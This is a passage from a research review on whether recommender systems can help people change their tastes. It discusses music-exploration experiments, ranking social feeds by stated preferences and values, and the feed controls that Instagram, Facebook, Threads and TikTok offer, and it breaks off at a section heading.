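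Likes per target song is a fairer measure, but the jump group heard 120 songs from the genre and the gradual groups only about 35, so the jump group had far more time to get bored. Participants could also do several rounds in a row, and Nonnemaker suggests that this may have tired the jump group in particular. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the jump group gave fewer likes in its first round than the gradual groups gave in their last two. But the gradual groups may also have heard target songs that were easier to like. Their paths entered the genre from the side nearest their own taste, so these songs were probably closer than average to what they already liked.

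Affinity is the measure closest to liking. It combines people's agreement with three statements, which say that they enjoy the genre, that their enjoyment has increased since the start, and that it has increased since the previous step. Because two of the three are about change, someone in the jump group who loved the genre from the first song through to the end might answer 6, 2 and 2, for a score of 3.3. Nobody answered the questions before the first round, so there is no baseline for measuring a shift.

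Participants' expectations may have widened the gap. The website told all participants that they would follow a unique path based on their current preferences, and that this path would be "both personalized and enjoyable". This was not true for the jump group, so some of their low scores may reflect disappointment with the website more than dislike of the genre.

The sample was also unusual. About half the participants came from XITE, mostly from the team that curates its music, and the rest came through the researchers' contacts. Professional curators probably find it easier than most people to get into an unfamiliar genre, and some may have guessed what their colleagues hoped to find. Of the 49 people who signed up, 19 never started, five stopped after listing their favourite songs and four left after the first round. Only those last four could have left because of what they heard, which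 makes the high dropout rate less of a worry, but four people could still noticeably change the averages of groups this small.

A gap of almost three points on a seven-point scale is too large to put down to chance, and probably too large for any one of these problems to explain. A gradual route therefore seems to be a more pleasant way into a distant genre. This result also fits the biased assimilation in the simulations, in which people reject recommendations far from their taste. It is much less certain that the gradual route makes people like the genre itself more. The experiment lasted at most 14 days, with no later follow-up, and Nonnemaker and colleagues note that they had no group receiving ordinary recommendations.

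### Listeners who had not asked for the music

The path method would work just as well if someone other than the listener picked the target, and Nonnemaker and colleagues warn that a platform could use it to promote sponsored or more profitable music. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2024) describes a more benign case, in which researchers chose the genre. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who did not often listen to electronic music, and gave them electronic music to listen to.

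The study lasted 12 weeks. For the first four, participants kept to their usual listening. For the next four, they heard a three-minute mix of electronic tracks every weekday, or one hour of music in total. Half the participants heard a different style in each of the 20 sessions, from ambient to techno, and the other half heard only trance, a fast, danceable style that fits the popular image of electronic music. The mixes then stopped, and the researchers questioned everyone again four weeks later. The final analysis covers the 94 people who took part regularly.

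Porcaro and colleagues measured openness by asking whether people would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week or every day, with one point for each yes. Scores rose slightly over the four weeks of listening (p = 0.10, which the researchers accepted as sufficient for an exploratory study). A month later, the difference from the start was no longer significant (p = 0.16). The researchers conclude that exposure raises openness and that the effect fades quickly once exposure stops. That would match the return to baseline in some of the simulations, but the difference between the two p-values is far too small to show that the effect faded. The median score was 4 out of 5 at all three points, so most people had little room to score higher.

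A separate test measured how quickly people could sort the names of electronic styles together with pleasant or unpleasant words. Their associations began slightly positive and moved toward neutral, the opposite of what one would expect if they were coming to like the music. This may be weak evidence about their taste, because listeners were never told which styles they were hearing and may not have connected a name like "vaporwave" with the music.

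Participants reported a clearer change when they looked back at the end of the study than their answers to the repeated questions had shown during it. In retrospect, they rated their appreciation of electronic music at 3.07 out of 5 before the study and 3.67 after it. The comparison is rough because the scales differ, but it is a reason for caution about the affinity scores in the path experiment, where two of the three statements asked people to judge how much they had changed.

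Participants' behavior also did not always match what they liked. After each mix, they could open a playlist of the full tracks. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group did so, compared with nine in the trance group, although the varied group seemed to like the music slightly less. Some people opened playlists after the sessions they had disliked most, so a recommender that counted those visits as signs of liking would have been wrong. Porcaro and colleagues put the playlists on YouTube so that the listening would not lead Spotify to recommend more electronic music, which may have happened in the six-week study.

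These experiments don't establish whether people change more when they choose the target themselves. The assigned listeners barely changed, while those who chose a genre and approached it gradually ended up fairly keen on it. But the path experiment used different questions, more music and a much smaller group of people, many of whom worked with music for a living. Choice alone is clearly not enough, because six people in that experiment also chose their genre but started listening to it immediately, and they finished with an affinity of 1.94. The experiment with assigned listeners also lacked a comparison group, since both of its groups heard electronic music.

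None of these studies directly tested the effect of choosing the genre. Such a test would pair participants, let one member of each pair choose a genre, and give both members playlists from it, so that only the choice differed.

### New tastes or discovered ones

Even a well-controlled rise in liking could mean that people had found out what they already liked. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, present a mathematical model in which this is the only thing that can happen. Each consumer has fixed tastes but does not know them, and estimates them from experience. After each experience, the estimate changes in proportion to the surprise:

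new estimate = old estimate + ω × (actual enjoyment − expected enjoyment)

The weight ω depends on what the person has tried before. For someone judging a single genre from one song at a time, ω is 1/t at the t-th song, so the estimate is the average enjoyment so far.

Suppose a listener would enjoy opera at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the first aria they hear is poor and gives them only 0.2. If every later aria gives them 0.6, their estimate of how much they enjoy opera rises to 0.40 after the second, 0.47 after the third and 0.52 after the fifth. On a graph, this would look like a developing taste, although by assumption the listener's taste never changed.

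The example suggests that tracking enjoyment of comparable songs is a better test than checking whether liking starts low and climbs. A listener's opinion of the genre rises in either case, but enjoyment of each new song should rise only if the listener's taste is changing, and stay about the same if the listener is discovering a taste they already had. The rising affinity in the path experiment is an opinion of the genre, so it fits either explanation. Likes for individual songs are closer to the right measure, but in the gradual groups the songs changed from round to round, and the jump group's likes declined. Discovery alone can't easily explain that decline, because people with fixed tastes should enjoy the hundredth song as much as the twentieth. The likely reason is boredom, which the model leaves out.

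Gradual routes may also be a poor way for listeners to learn their own tastes, because the songs in the middle are likely to be mixtures of genres. Della Lena and colleagues prove that people in the model learn their tastes fastest when they try one thing at a time, each equally often. Mixtures slow learning and can even stop it. For example, a listener might expect to enjoy electronic beats at 0.7 and choral singing at 0.4, when the true values are 0.5 and 0.6. They would expect 0.55 from a song that is half of each and get exactly that, so they would learn nothing about either. Some mixtures even raise a person's opinion of something they already overrate.

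So the jump group may have been right not to care much for the genre, since they heard 120 songs from it, more than three times as many as the gradual groups. The gradual groups formed their higher opinion from about 35 songs, most likely from the part of the genre that suited them best. But people in the model never give up, whereas a real listener who dislikes the first ten arias may stop listening. Finding the part of opera that suits them is also a good result for someone whose goal is to enjoy it.

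People's existing taste does seem to predict which pieces they will prefer in an unfamiliar genre. In *Recommending for the Audience*, Willemsen and Liang put on an opera recital and a choir concert for people who mostly did not listen to such music. They predicted each person's preferences from their Spotify profile, using the same matching on four audio features that produced the personalised score in the six-week study. At the recital, the typical rating was about 4 out of 5 on first hearing, and pieces in the top half of a person's predicted ranking scored 0.26 points higher than those in the bottom half. At the choir concert, the predictions picked the preferred song of a pair 64% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing the more popular position in the running order.

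The predictions were weak, and a live singer in front of a willing audience may be easier to like than a recording. But a single evening leaves little time for a taste to develop, so most of this enjoyment probably came from tastes the audience already had. Exploration tools may also help partly by finding music that suits people's existing tastes. Someone who wants to like opera and finds three arias they love has no reason to care whether their taste changed or was already there. The difference matters to someone who has tried the best-matched arias and still doesn't enjoy them, because better matching can do little more for them, and none of these studies shows that continued listening would help.

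## Social media feeds ranked by what users say they want

Research on social media has mostly asked whether people want the posts their feeds already show them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked this of 806 American Twitter users a few months before the platform became X. Users only slightly preferred the posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm to the newest posts from accounts they followed, and for political posts, they preferred the newest ones. Re-ranking the same posts by what people said they wanted made the feed calmer, but it also removed posts from the political side they opposed.

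### Posts that Twitter chose and posts that users wanted

For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based feed and the first ten from a chronological feed of the accounts that person followed. Participants went through both sets in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter (yes, indifferent or no) and how it made them feel. After a political tweet, they also said how they now felt about their own political side and the other one. People could take part once in each of four waves, and the 806 users took part a total of 1,730 times.

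When people were asked what they wanted to see, the algorithm's tweets scored 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the chronological ones. This advantage is tiny, even though Milli and colleagues point out that the algorithm greatly increases the time people spend on the platform. Among political tweets, the algorithm's choices scored 0.18 standard deviations lower. Of the political tweets it chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility toward the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed.

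The researchers then constructed a third, hypothetical feed. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept the ten with the highest scores. If someone said yes to seven tweets and was indifferent to six, the feed would contain those seven plus three of the six, picked at random. This feed was less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's own, and contained less anger, sadness and anxiety.

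Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preferences may therefore reinforce echo chambers more than Twitter's engagement algorithm did. That algorithm showed people more tweets from the other side than the chronological feed did (16% of political tweets, compared with 11%). But when the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed matched stated preferences equally well, was much less divisive and did not reinforce echo chambers.

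Nobody used the third feed, and it was bound to match people's stated preferences because the researchers built it from the same answers they would have used to judge it. It also drew on only 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement. Milli and colleagues suggest that users might welcome civil posts from the other political side if there were more of them to choose from.

The question is also ambiguous. A person who says yes to a tweet may already enjoy such tweets, or may think they ought to read more of them. The user with the comedy clips could say yes to a documentary because they think they ought to watch more documentaries, and still scroll past it.

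### Turning wishes into a ranking

Rating every post is too much work for users of a real feed. In two research systems, users instead state their preferences about general values, such as wisdom or tolerance, and a language model rates how strongly each post expresses those values. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that re-orders a user's X feed by any of 78 values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges them in a circle. Neighbours on the circle, such as caring and tolerance, tend to go together, while opposites, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

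The second system works as follows. It first collects a few hundred posts from the user's "For You" feed. A language model reads each post, including its images and links, and rates how strongly it supports each of the 19 values, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (strongly). The user sets a slider for each value between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more), with 0 as the default. The system multiplies each rating *v* by the matching slider setting *w* and adds up the results:

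score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Finally it sorts the posts by score. Tied posts stay in the order X gave them.

In an invented example, a user gives "connection to nature" a weight of 1 and "pleasure" a weight of −0.5. An excerpt from a documentary about coral reefs, rated 5 for nature and 2 for pleasure, scores 5 − 1 = 4. A funny video of a seal, rated 3 for nature and 5 for pleasure, scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. A comedy clip, rated 0 for nature and 6 for pleasure, scores −3 and ranks last. Alexandria uses the same calculation with a coarser rating scale, from 0 to 2.

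This score doesn't predict what the user will click or watch, unlike the engagement score that X or Instagram would compute. But both systems can only re-order posts that X has already selected. Alexandria re-orders about 70 posts at a time, so if X's candidate generation has left out every documentary, no slider setting can make one appear. The commercial controls that platforms now offer could in principle draw on more posts, because a platform has access to its whole catalogue.

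Alexandria scores a post by adding up the values it expresses, so a post that weakly expresses five values the user wants will rank above a post that strongly expresses one of them, by 5 points to 2 if all the weights are 1. This probably matters in practice, because people with access to the full library adjusted about half of its 78 values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that re-ranked feeds contained more of every group of values, even though users had asked for less of some. The method seems to favour posts that express many values of any kind.

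The language models were reasonably good at identifying values in posts. Kolluri and colleagues had five people rate a sample of posts on 12 of the values, and the model's judgments of whether a value was present matched theirs 81% of the time. In both projects, the model's ratings were closer to the human average than a typical individual's were. This is partly because people disagree a good deal about what a post expresses, so a user may not see the value that the model detected in a post.

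### What people ask for depends on the list

To build the library, Kolluri and colleagues collected 145 values from six existing lists, some from psychology and some written for social media. They dropped those that nobody could judge from a single post, such as the diversity of a feed, and merged values that usually appeared in the same posts. They then tested the extension in interviews with 12 people and an experiment with 257.

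In the experiment, 44 people had the full library and the rest had only one of the six lists. Everyone re-ranked their own feed for about ten minutes. Of those with the full library, 72% asked for more "knowledge, informativeness" and 55% for more "wisdom". The value with the highest average weight was "cheerful", which suggests that people did not want only educational content. They most often asked for less spam and "collectivism".

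Some of this probably reflects the design of the extension, which first showed users of the full library five values, including "knowledge, informativeness" and "collectivism". The choice of values on offer also affected the weights people set. People who had "equality" on a short list gave it an average weight of 0.50, but those with the full library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues think that the second group found more precise ways to say what they wanted, such as "tolerance" or "broadminded". That is plausible, but it also means that a recommender could record two different targets for the same person depending on which values it offered.

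In the interviews, 10 of the 12 participants preferred the full library to a single list, and many said they felt more in control of their feeds than usual. One complained that X's "not interested" button had no lasting effect, because one wrong turn led back to the same topics. These are reports of satisfaction from one session of 30 to 45 minutes. Kolluri and colleagues do not establish whether people would keep using such a feed or return to the engagement ranking, or whether it would change their attitudes or behaviour.

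### Whether people can recognise the feed they asked for

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether users can see a difference when a feed is re-ranked to follow their settings. In the first, 141 people filled in a 57-item questionnaire about what mattered to them in life. The researchers then ranked each person's own X feed by one of that person's most important values and showed it, unlabelled, next to X's ranking. Participants had to pick the feed with more content reflecting that value.

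Participants picked the correct feed in 76% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Assuming they guessed at random when they could not tell the feeds apart, they recognised the difference in about half of the trials. Accuracy varied widely between values. It was 90% for "connection to nature" and 89% for "equality", but only 47% for "respect", meaning avoiding upsetting or harming others. Posts about nature are presumably easier to notice than posts in which people avoid being rude.

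The second experiment gave 250 people the sliders and let them move between one and five of them, or all 19, depending on their group. People who changed a single value later recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed more than one. On the same assumption about guessing, the second group truly recognised it in a little under a quarter of trials. So people can ask for a complicated mixture, but most of the time they cannot tell that they got it. This would make it hard for them to notice a recommender that followed their wishes badly, or followed someone else's.

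The slider settings were moderately related to what people cared about. Among the 47 people who could use all the sliders, the average correlation between settings and questionnaire answers was 0.39. There is no reason to expect a perfect correlation, since someone can value tradition without wanting to read about it on X.

The resulting order had almost no correlation with X's own (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. A random shuffle of the same posts would also have a correlation near zero, so the two rankings are unrelated rather than opposed. The content of the feeds is more informative. Pleasure and novelty were the strongest values in X's ranking. The users' own settings raised values related to the welfare of others by 4.5 points on the researchers' scale and those related to status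 and success by 1.3.

The first experiment showed that the method changes what people see in their feeds, often enough for them to notice. The second showed that making noticeable changes gets harder as people's wishes get more complicated. Neither experiment included a question about which feed people liked better.

### Why people engage with news they do not endorse

People who ask for more caring and less status-seeking in their feeds still click on other things. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 why. Each participant had a minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal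 feed.

Participants gave clearly more coins to high-quality sources, but they engaged about equally with high- and low-quality sources. When asked why feeds fill up with material they don't value, they said that controversy attracts reactions, that platforms make money from those reactions, and that the most opinionated users react most and so have the most influence on what spreads. One participant had liked a conspiracy post and then received many similar posts.

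These answers better explain why a feed contains such posts than why a person reacts to them. In the test, the researchers chose the eight posts, and no engagement algorithm was involved. The more likely causes of the reactions are habit, inattention and quick emotional responses, which Kim and colleagues take from earlier research. The test encouraged all three by showing a timer and telling participants to react instinctively.

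The study cannot show how common the gap is, because the researchers deliberately left out the four people who did not have one. They also defined the gap broadly, counting anyone who engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed and then gave that type of content one coin or less. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts is 1.25 each, so one coin is close to an even share. Someone who gave one coin wanted about a tenth of their feed to be low-quality news, and reacting to one such post hardly contradicts that.

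In the second part, participants built an ideal feed from 15 posts for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Most wanted the feed to be balanced and accurate. Their feeds resembled an engagement ranking less than random selections did, and had more trustworthy sources at the top. The feeds were also about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ranking by stated preferences need not lead to echo chambers.

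The two studies asked different questions, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the Twitter audit. Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim and colleagues asked them to design a feed for an invented person, in front of an interviewer, from a balanced set of posts. One participant wanted the invented person to see opposing views so as not to get stuck in a preconception. People may sincerely believe that a balanced feed is good and still reject opposing posts in their own. If so, asking users "what should a feed like yours contain?" will give a recommender a different target from asking "do you want more of this?", and the first target is probably closer to a meta-preference.

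Two participants wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which outlets were reliable, and they ended up choosing much as an engagement algorithm would. Two others deliberately chose that way because they thought a platform's job was to keep people watching.

### Helping people put a long-term goal into words

Sliders work best for people who already know what they want, but many people who tried Alexandria had no particular values in mind beforehand. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a system that proposes long-term goals to people based on what they do on their computers and lets them correct those goals.

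Before Tempo starts, users answer twelve questions about their roles, routines, stresses and priorities. Tempo then takes screenshots and has a language model describe them. It groups these descriptions into actions, such as looking up a footballer's career after a chat with a friend, then into recurring activities, and finally into personal strivings, the psychologist Robert Emmons's term for pursuits that a person keeps returning to. Users can then reword, merge or delete strivings, or move an activity from one striving to another, and Tempo has to preserve these edits.

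Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and rated the accuracy of its statements at 1.25 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3. A version without the twelve answers scored about as well on accuracy, but participants gave 73% of its statements a positive rating for matching their priorities, compared with 87% for the full version. So the system could describe what people were doing by observing them, but it needed their own account to identify what mattered to them. This fits the argument that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour alone.

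Screenshots would give Tempo little evidence of a wish that the user has barely acted on. If someone who mostly watches clips wants to watch documentaries instead, a week of screenshots would show many clips and perhaps one abandoned documentary. Tempo would have to learn of the wish from the questionnaire or from an edit.

A system that suggests goals might also influence them. One participant said the version without the twelve answers used descriptions they would never have chosen for themselves "but that I should consider using in the future". The participant may have learned something about themselves, or may have adopted a flattering description because a computer offered it. The full version also sometimes made confident mistakes about people, and one participant had to point out that they were not becoming a software engineer. If a recommender steered toward goals like these, users'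 corrections would be an important safeguard, and participants found it easier to edit goals well when they could see which activities a goal was based on.

Tempo has not been connected to a feed. Sapkota and colleagues measured whether people recognised themselves in the statements, which does not yet show what they would watch or come to like.

### A Facebook experiment without results

A more direct approach is to ask people repeatedly about their experience and have the ranking learn from their answers. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (Stray and Hadfield, 2023), a WIRED article also titled *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better*, announced an experiment of this kind with volunteers on Facebook, in collaboration with its owner, Meta. The researchers planned to ask participants repeatedly over three months about good experiences on Facebook, such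 as spending time with friends or getting useful advice. They would then model how the answers depended on the sources and topics in each person's feed. In a second round, Facebook would select the posts predicted to lead to the best answers over time.

No published results have turned up, and it is unclear whether the experiment ever ran. In March 2023 the researchers had not started it, and they warned that either side could still derail the project. Their contract guaranteed them a scientific publication and, if the project stopped, the freedom to explain why, so the lack of any public update is hard to interpret.

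The loss is considerable, because this was the only one of these projects designed to optimise for how people felt months later instead of how they rated a post today. The researchers had chosen the outcome themselves, so success would not have been user-directed change. But they wanted a technique that would work with any survey question. In principle, one could ask each participant how much they had enjoyed the last few documentaries they watched, and train the model to learn which feeds increased that enjoyment.

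### Facebook users who chose their news outlets again

The best evidence on whether a change lasts comes from *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2026), a working paper from Tel Aviv University. Its experiment recruited more than 3,000 American Facebook users for five weeks and changed which news pages they followed, without changing Facebook's ranking. The changes people made were still in place four weeks later.

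At the start, participants marked their ideal combination of political slant and reliability on a grid, and the researchers compared it with the pages each participant followed. Most people followed outlets that were more partisan and less reliable than they said they wanted. The average gap in slant was about the distance between MSNBC and *The New York Times*, and the gap in reliability was 15 points out of 100.

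People had mostly ended up in this position without deliberately choosing it. Only 28% said they typically found the news pages they followed by searching, while the rest followed pages because someone had shared a post or Facebook had suggested the page. Seventy per cent could not remember the last news page they had followed, and of those who thought they could, only 8% named the right one. This also affects how to interpret the Twitter audit, because its chronological feed came from the accounts people followed, and following an account is often not a deliberate statement of preference.

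A week later, the researchers randomly assigned participants to several groups. One group saw a page listing 12 news outlets they did not follow and the ones they did, with one-click buttons to follow or unfollow each. A second group learned how reliable various outlets were but did not get the page. Other groups got the page with information about reliability or slant, and a control group got nothing.

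Of the people who saw only the page with buttons, 71% changed at least one outlet. Information without the buttons had no detectable effect. In every group that had the buttons, the set of outlets became less partisan and moved closer to the ideal people had marked at the start. Reliability rose when people also received information about it, which makes sense because their guesses about their own outlets' reliability had a correlation of only 0.19 with the actual ratings.

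The selection of outlets on offer may explain part of the shift. The 12 outlets covered the whole political spectrum, and none had low reliability. If someone follows four strongly left-leaning pages and adds two at random from this list, the average slant of their pages will usually move toward the centre, which is where most people had placed their ideal. However, Braghieri and colleagues report that people tended to choose outlets that brought them closer to their own ideal, and argue that curiosity about new outlets does not explain the results. To check whether people were trying to please the researchers, they had one group withdraw access to their Facebook data before choosing, then asked for access again at the end. The results were similar.

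Four weeks later, participants who had used the buttons trusted the news on Facebook more and were more satisfied with it. Among those who let the researchers track their browsing, following an outlet's page through the experiment more than doubled the chance of visiting that outlet during the next month.

The new follows lasted, but that does not show a lasting change in users' tastes. A follow stays in place until someone cancels it, and most people rarely think about the pages they follow, so the same inertia that had kept the unwanted outlets in place would keep the new ones there too. This is very useful for a user who wants a different feed, because one decision made in a calm moment keeps affecting the feed later, even when the user is acting on impulse.

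Of the studies covered here, the one by Braghieri and colleagues comes closest to measuring benefit as defined earlier. It had a target for each person, a randomised control group, and a measure of distance from the target in both groups. But that distance was based on which outlets a person followed, not how much the person liked them. The researchers assume that people already have the preferences they state and find it hard to act on them.

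### Why a satisfying feed is not yet a changed taste

The table shows what each study measured. The planned Facebook experiment is missing because it has no results.

| Study | What people were shown | Satisfaction | Behaviour | Change in liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | First ten posts of each feed | Rating of each post | No | No |
| Kolluri and colleagues | Feed re-ordered live | Interviews with 12 people | Choice of values | No |
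| Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | Values expressed in each feed | No, only recognition and effort | Slider settings | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Feeds built for invented people | Comments in interviews | One minute of reactions | No |
| Sapkota and colleagues | No feed | Ratings of goal statements | Edits to goals | No |
| Braghieri and colleagues | Pages followed | Trust and satisfaction after four weeks | Follows and visits to news sites | Not among the main results |

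The last column matters because all the others can improve while a person's taste stays the same. Suppose the user with the clips says yes to documentaries and no to clips, and a tool like Alexandria raises the share of documentaries at the top of their feed from 10% to 50%. The share they approve of is now five times as large, even if they enjoy a typical documentary no more than before.

In the opposite case, a user has always loved documentaries, but the engagement ranking placed them low in the feed. This user's satisfaction also rises, with good reason, but their preferences did not need to change. A study that records only satisfaction would count both users as the same kind of success.

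Ranking by today's answers could even make it harder for users to change their preferences. The first user may honestly say no to a documentary that bored them, and the system would then show fewer documentaries. Listeners on the gradual routes into a new music genre liked fewer songs as they moved away from familiar music. A feed that responded to every such dip would return to familiar music before the listener reached the new genre. To avoid this, a recommender has to keep users' long-term wishes separate from their immediate reactions and decide how much each should count, which none of these systems does.

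Months of exposure to a re-ranked feed might still change what people like, and the evidence here does not rule this out. A study that switched people back to the ordinary feed could not rely on what they watched afterwards. As Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest, the engagement algorithm might have learned from clicks on the promoted posts and kept recommending similar ones, so viewing could stay high without any change in taste. Researchers would still need to ask people how much they enjoyed the same few films before and after.

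## The controls that Instagram, Facebook, Threads and TikTok now offer

Instagram, Facebook, Threads and TikTok now let users say which topics they want to see more or less of. Unlike the research tools described above, these controls can in principle draw on a platform's whole catalogue. But users can only ask for changes to what they see, not for help learning to like something, and some requests expire within days. In the most relevant independent test, which examined TikTok's "Not interested" button, unwanted topics often came back once the test accounts stopped pressing it.

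### What users can ask for

Instagram's tool, called Your Algorithm, shows users an AI-written summary of the topics that shape their recommendations and lets them type in topics they want more or less of. Instagram launched it for Reels, the app's short videos, in 2025 (*Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*), and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. One setting covers all three. Posts that appear because of a listed interest carry a label such as "From Running".

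In a June statement reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained why such a tool had become possible. Ranking systems represent each post as coordinates on a kind of map, with similar posts close together, but people can't read the coordinates. Language models can now describe clusters of posts in ordinary words that users can read and edit. Mosseri said Instagram was also working on letting users request particular people, moods and types of content.

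Facebook has a tool of the same name, and since October 13, 2026 users have been able to tell it what they want in plain language. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that when someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it. Users could therefore ask for a quality, such as "calmer" or "more in-depth", as well as a topic. They could even type "I'd like to learn to enjoy documentaries". But Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, presents the tool as a way to see more or less of something, so the user would probably just get more documentaries.

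In November, Meta's engineers published an explanation of how the Facebook tool works. When a user adds an interest, the system gives that topic extra weight for a limited period, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026).

On Threads, users can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want more or less of. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) suggests that users ask for more posts during a live basketball game, or fewer about a TV show they haven't caught up on. The request changes the feed for three days, and other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. In June Threads added a private version, Your Algo, which lets users choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days, according to a TechCrunch overview reprinted in Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026).

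Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that the app turns down some requests, mainly because it doesn't allow or recommend that kind of content or doesn't have enough of it yet. The second reason suggests that Threads looks for matching posts beyond those the feed would have picked anyway.

TikTok's Manage Topics tool has sliders for about a dozen preset topics, such as nature, pets, and food and drink. Someone who wants documentaries could turn up "nature", but a ten-second clip of a baby seal would presumably count as nature too. eWeek's *TikTok Gives Users More Control Over AI Videos* (2025) describes a newer setting, based on a quality other than topic, that controls how much AI-generated video appears. Engadget's *TikTok is making it easier to control what is (and isn't)* quotes TikTok's warning that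 the sliders "won't eliminate any topics entirely". In Thurrott's *TikTok Adds More Granular Controls for its Algorithmic ‘For You’ Feed*, the company says the sliders add to the other ways users shape their feeds, including likes, searches and "simply enjoying content".

| Control | What it accepts | How long a request lasts | How later behaviour counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, Your Algorithm | Topics the user types in | No duration given | No rule given |
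| Facebook, Your Algorithm | Topics, and descriptions in the user's own words | Extra weight for a limited period after adding an interest | Combined with the request |
| Threads, Dear Algo and Your Algo | Topics | Three days, or a choice of one, three or seven | Engaging with the results can extend the effect |
| TikTok, Manage Topics | Preset topics, and the amount of AI-generated video | No end date given | Combined with the slider settings |

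### A request for less celebrity news, followed by three celebrity clips

Suppose a user asks for less celebrity news and then watches three celebrity clips. The effect on the feed depends on how the platform treats the request. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 posts in the user's feed were celebrity news, and the request cuts that to 5. If the platform ranked posts by behaviour alone, each clip watched would add 4 to the original 20, for a total of 32 after three clips.

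If the request is a fixed rule, it works as a cap, and the feed stays at 5 whatever the user watches. If it is one weighted signal, it subtracts 15 from the number based on the user's behaviour, so after the clips the feed contains 32 − 15 = 17. If it is temporary, the cap lasts three days, after which the number depends only on behaviour.

| Celebrity posts per 100 | Just after the request | After three clips, on day two | On day four |
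|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted signal | 5 | 17 | 17 |
| Temporary request | 5 | 5 | 32 |

At first, the user cannot tell these designs apart. By day four, the user who made the temporary request sees more celebrity news than before they asked, because the ranking kept learning from the clips while the request was in effect. A real system might learn more slowly during the request, or not at all, but a test covering only the first day would miss the problem.

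Word filters come closest to a fixed rule. TikTok lets users block words and filters out similar ones, while Meta's *User Control* lists an option to hide suggested posts whose captions or hashtags contain chosen words. TikTok's sliders seem to be weighted signals, as are Facebook's requests, which give new interests an initial boost. Facebook had already introduced a "Show more" button in 2022 that briefly raised a post's ranking score, according to Search Engine Land's *Facebook offers new ways to customize your feed*. It later renamed the button "Interested".

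Requests on Threads are temporary, but Hayes says that if users engage with lots of the posts they asked for, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing such posts. That suits someone who already likes documentaries but rarely sees them in their feed. Someone who finds documentaries dull but wants to like them would get at most a week of them, probably skip most, and then return to a feed that is no more likely to show documentaries than before. The listeners who explored a new music genre with Spotify playlists had six weeks, and even they showed no clear change in taste.

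### Which should prevail

Christoph Trattner, who researches news recommenders, argues that a deliberate request should often outrank later behaviour. The main example in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) is someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness.

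Trattner would let a platform adapt a soft request such as "show less" to the user's behaviour, as long as it makes clear what the request means. But if a user removes a topic or pauses it for a month, the platform should keep to that choice until the month ends or the user changes their mind, even if the user reads a related article. In the celebrity case, the rise from 5 to 17 might be acceptable after a request for "less", but any rise would be wrong after a request for "none until January".

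One reason to let behaviour count is that people forget their settings. A permanent rule could last long after the user stopped wanting it, like the forgotten follows in the Facebook news experiment. An end date with a reminder would prevent most of these cases. Behaviour is also sometimes a better guide than a request that reflects a passing wish. Someone who asks for less celebrity news after one irritating story may be content with the celebrity clips they watch for the rest of the year.

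Instagram lets users reset their whole feed, and Netsafe's *Control your scroll*, a guide to TikTok, lists a refresh option among the app's tools. Trattner points out that after an Instagram reset, later interactions make recommendations personal again. A user who keeps watching celebrity clips would therefore probably get celebrity news back, and would also have lost the useful parts of their profile.

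Trattner also wants platforms to explain what will replace the content a user removes. In the example, the request frees 15 places in every 100. If the ranking fills them with whatever the user is next most likely to watch, the user will get 15 more comedy clips instead of the documentaries they wanted.

Trattner is mainly concerned with removing unwanted topics. For users who want to learn to like something, the experiment with gradual routes into a music genre suggests a compromise. In that experiment, a listener's dislikes changed the route but not the target genre. Similarly, a feed could let the user's request decide how many documentaries to show and for how long, and let the user's reactions decide which ones.

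### Tests of whether the controls work

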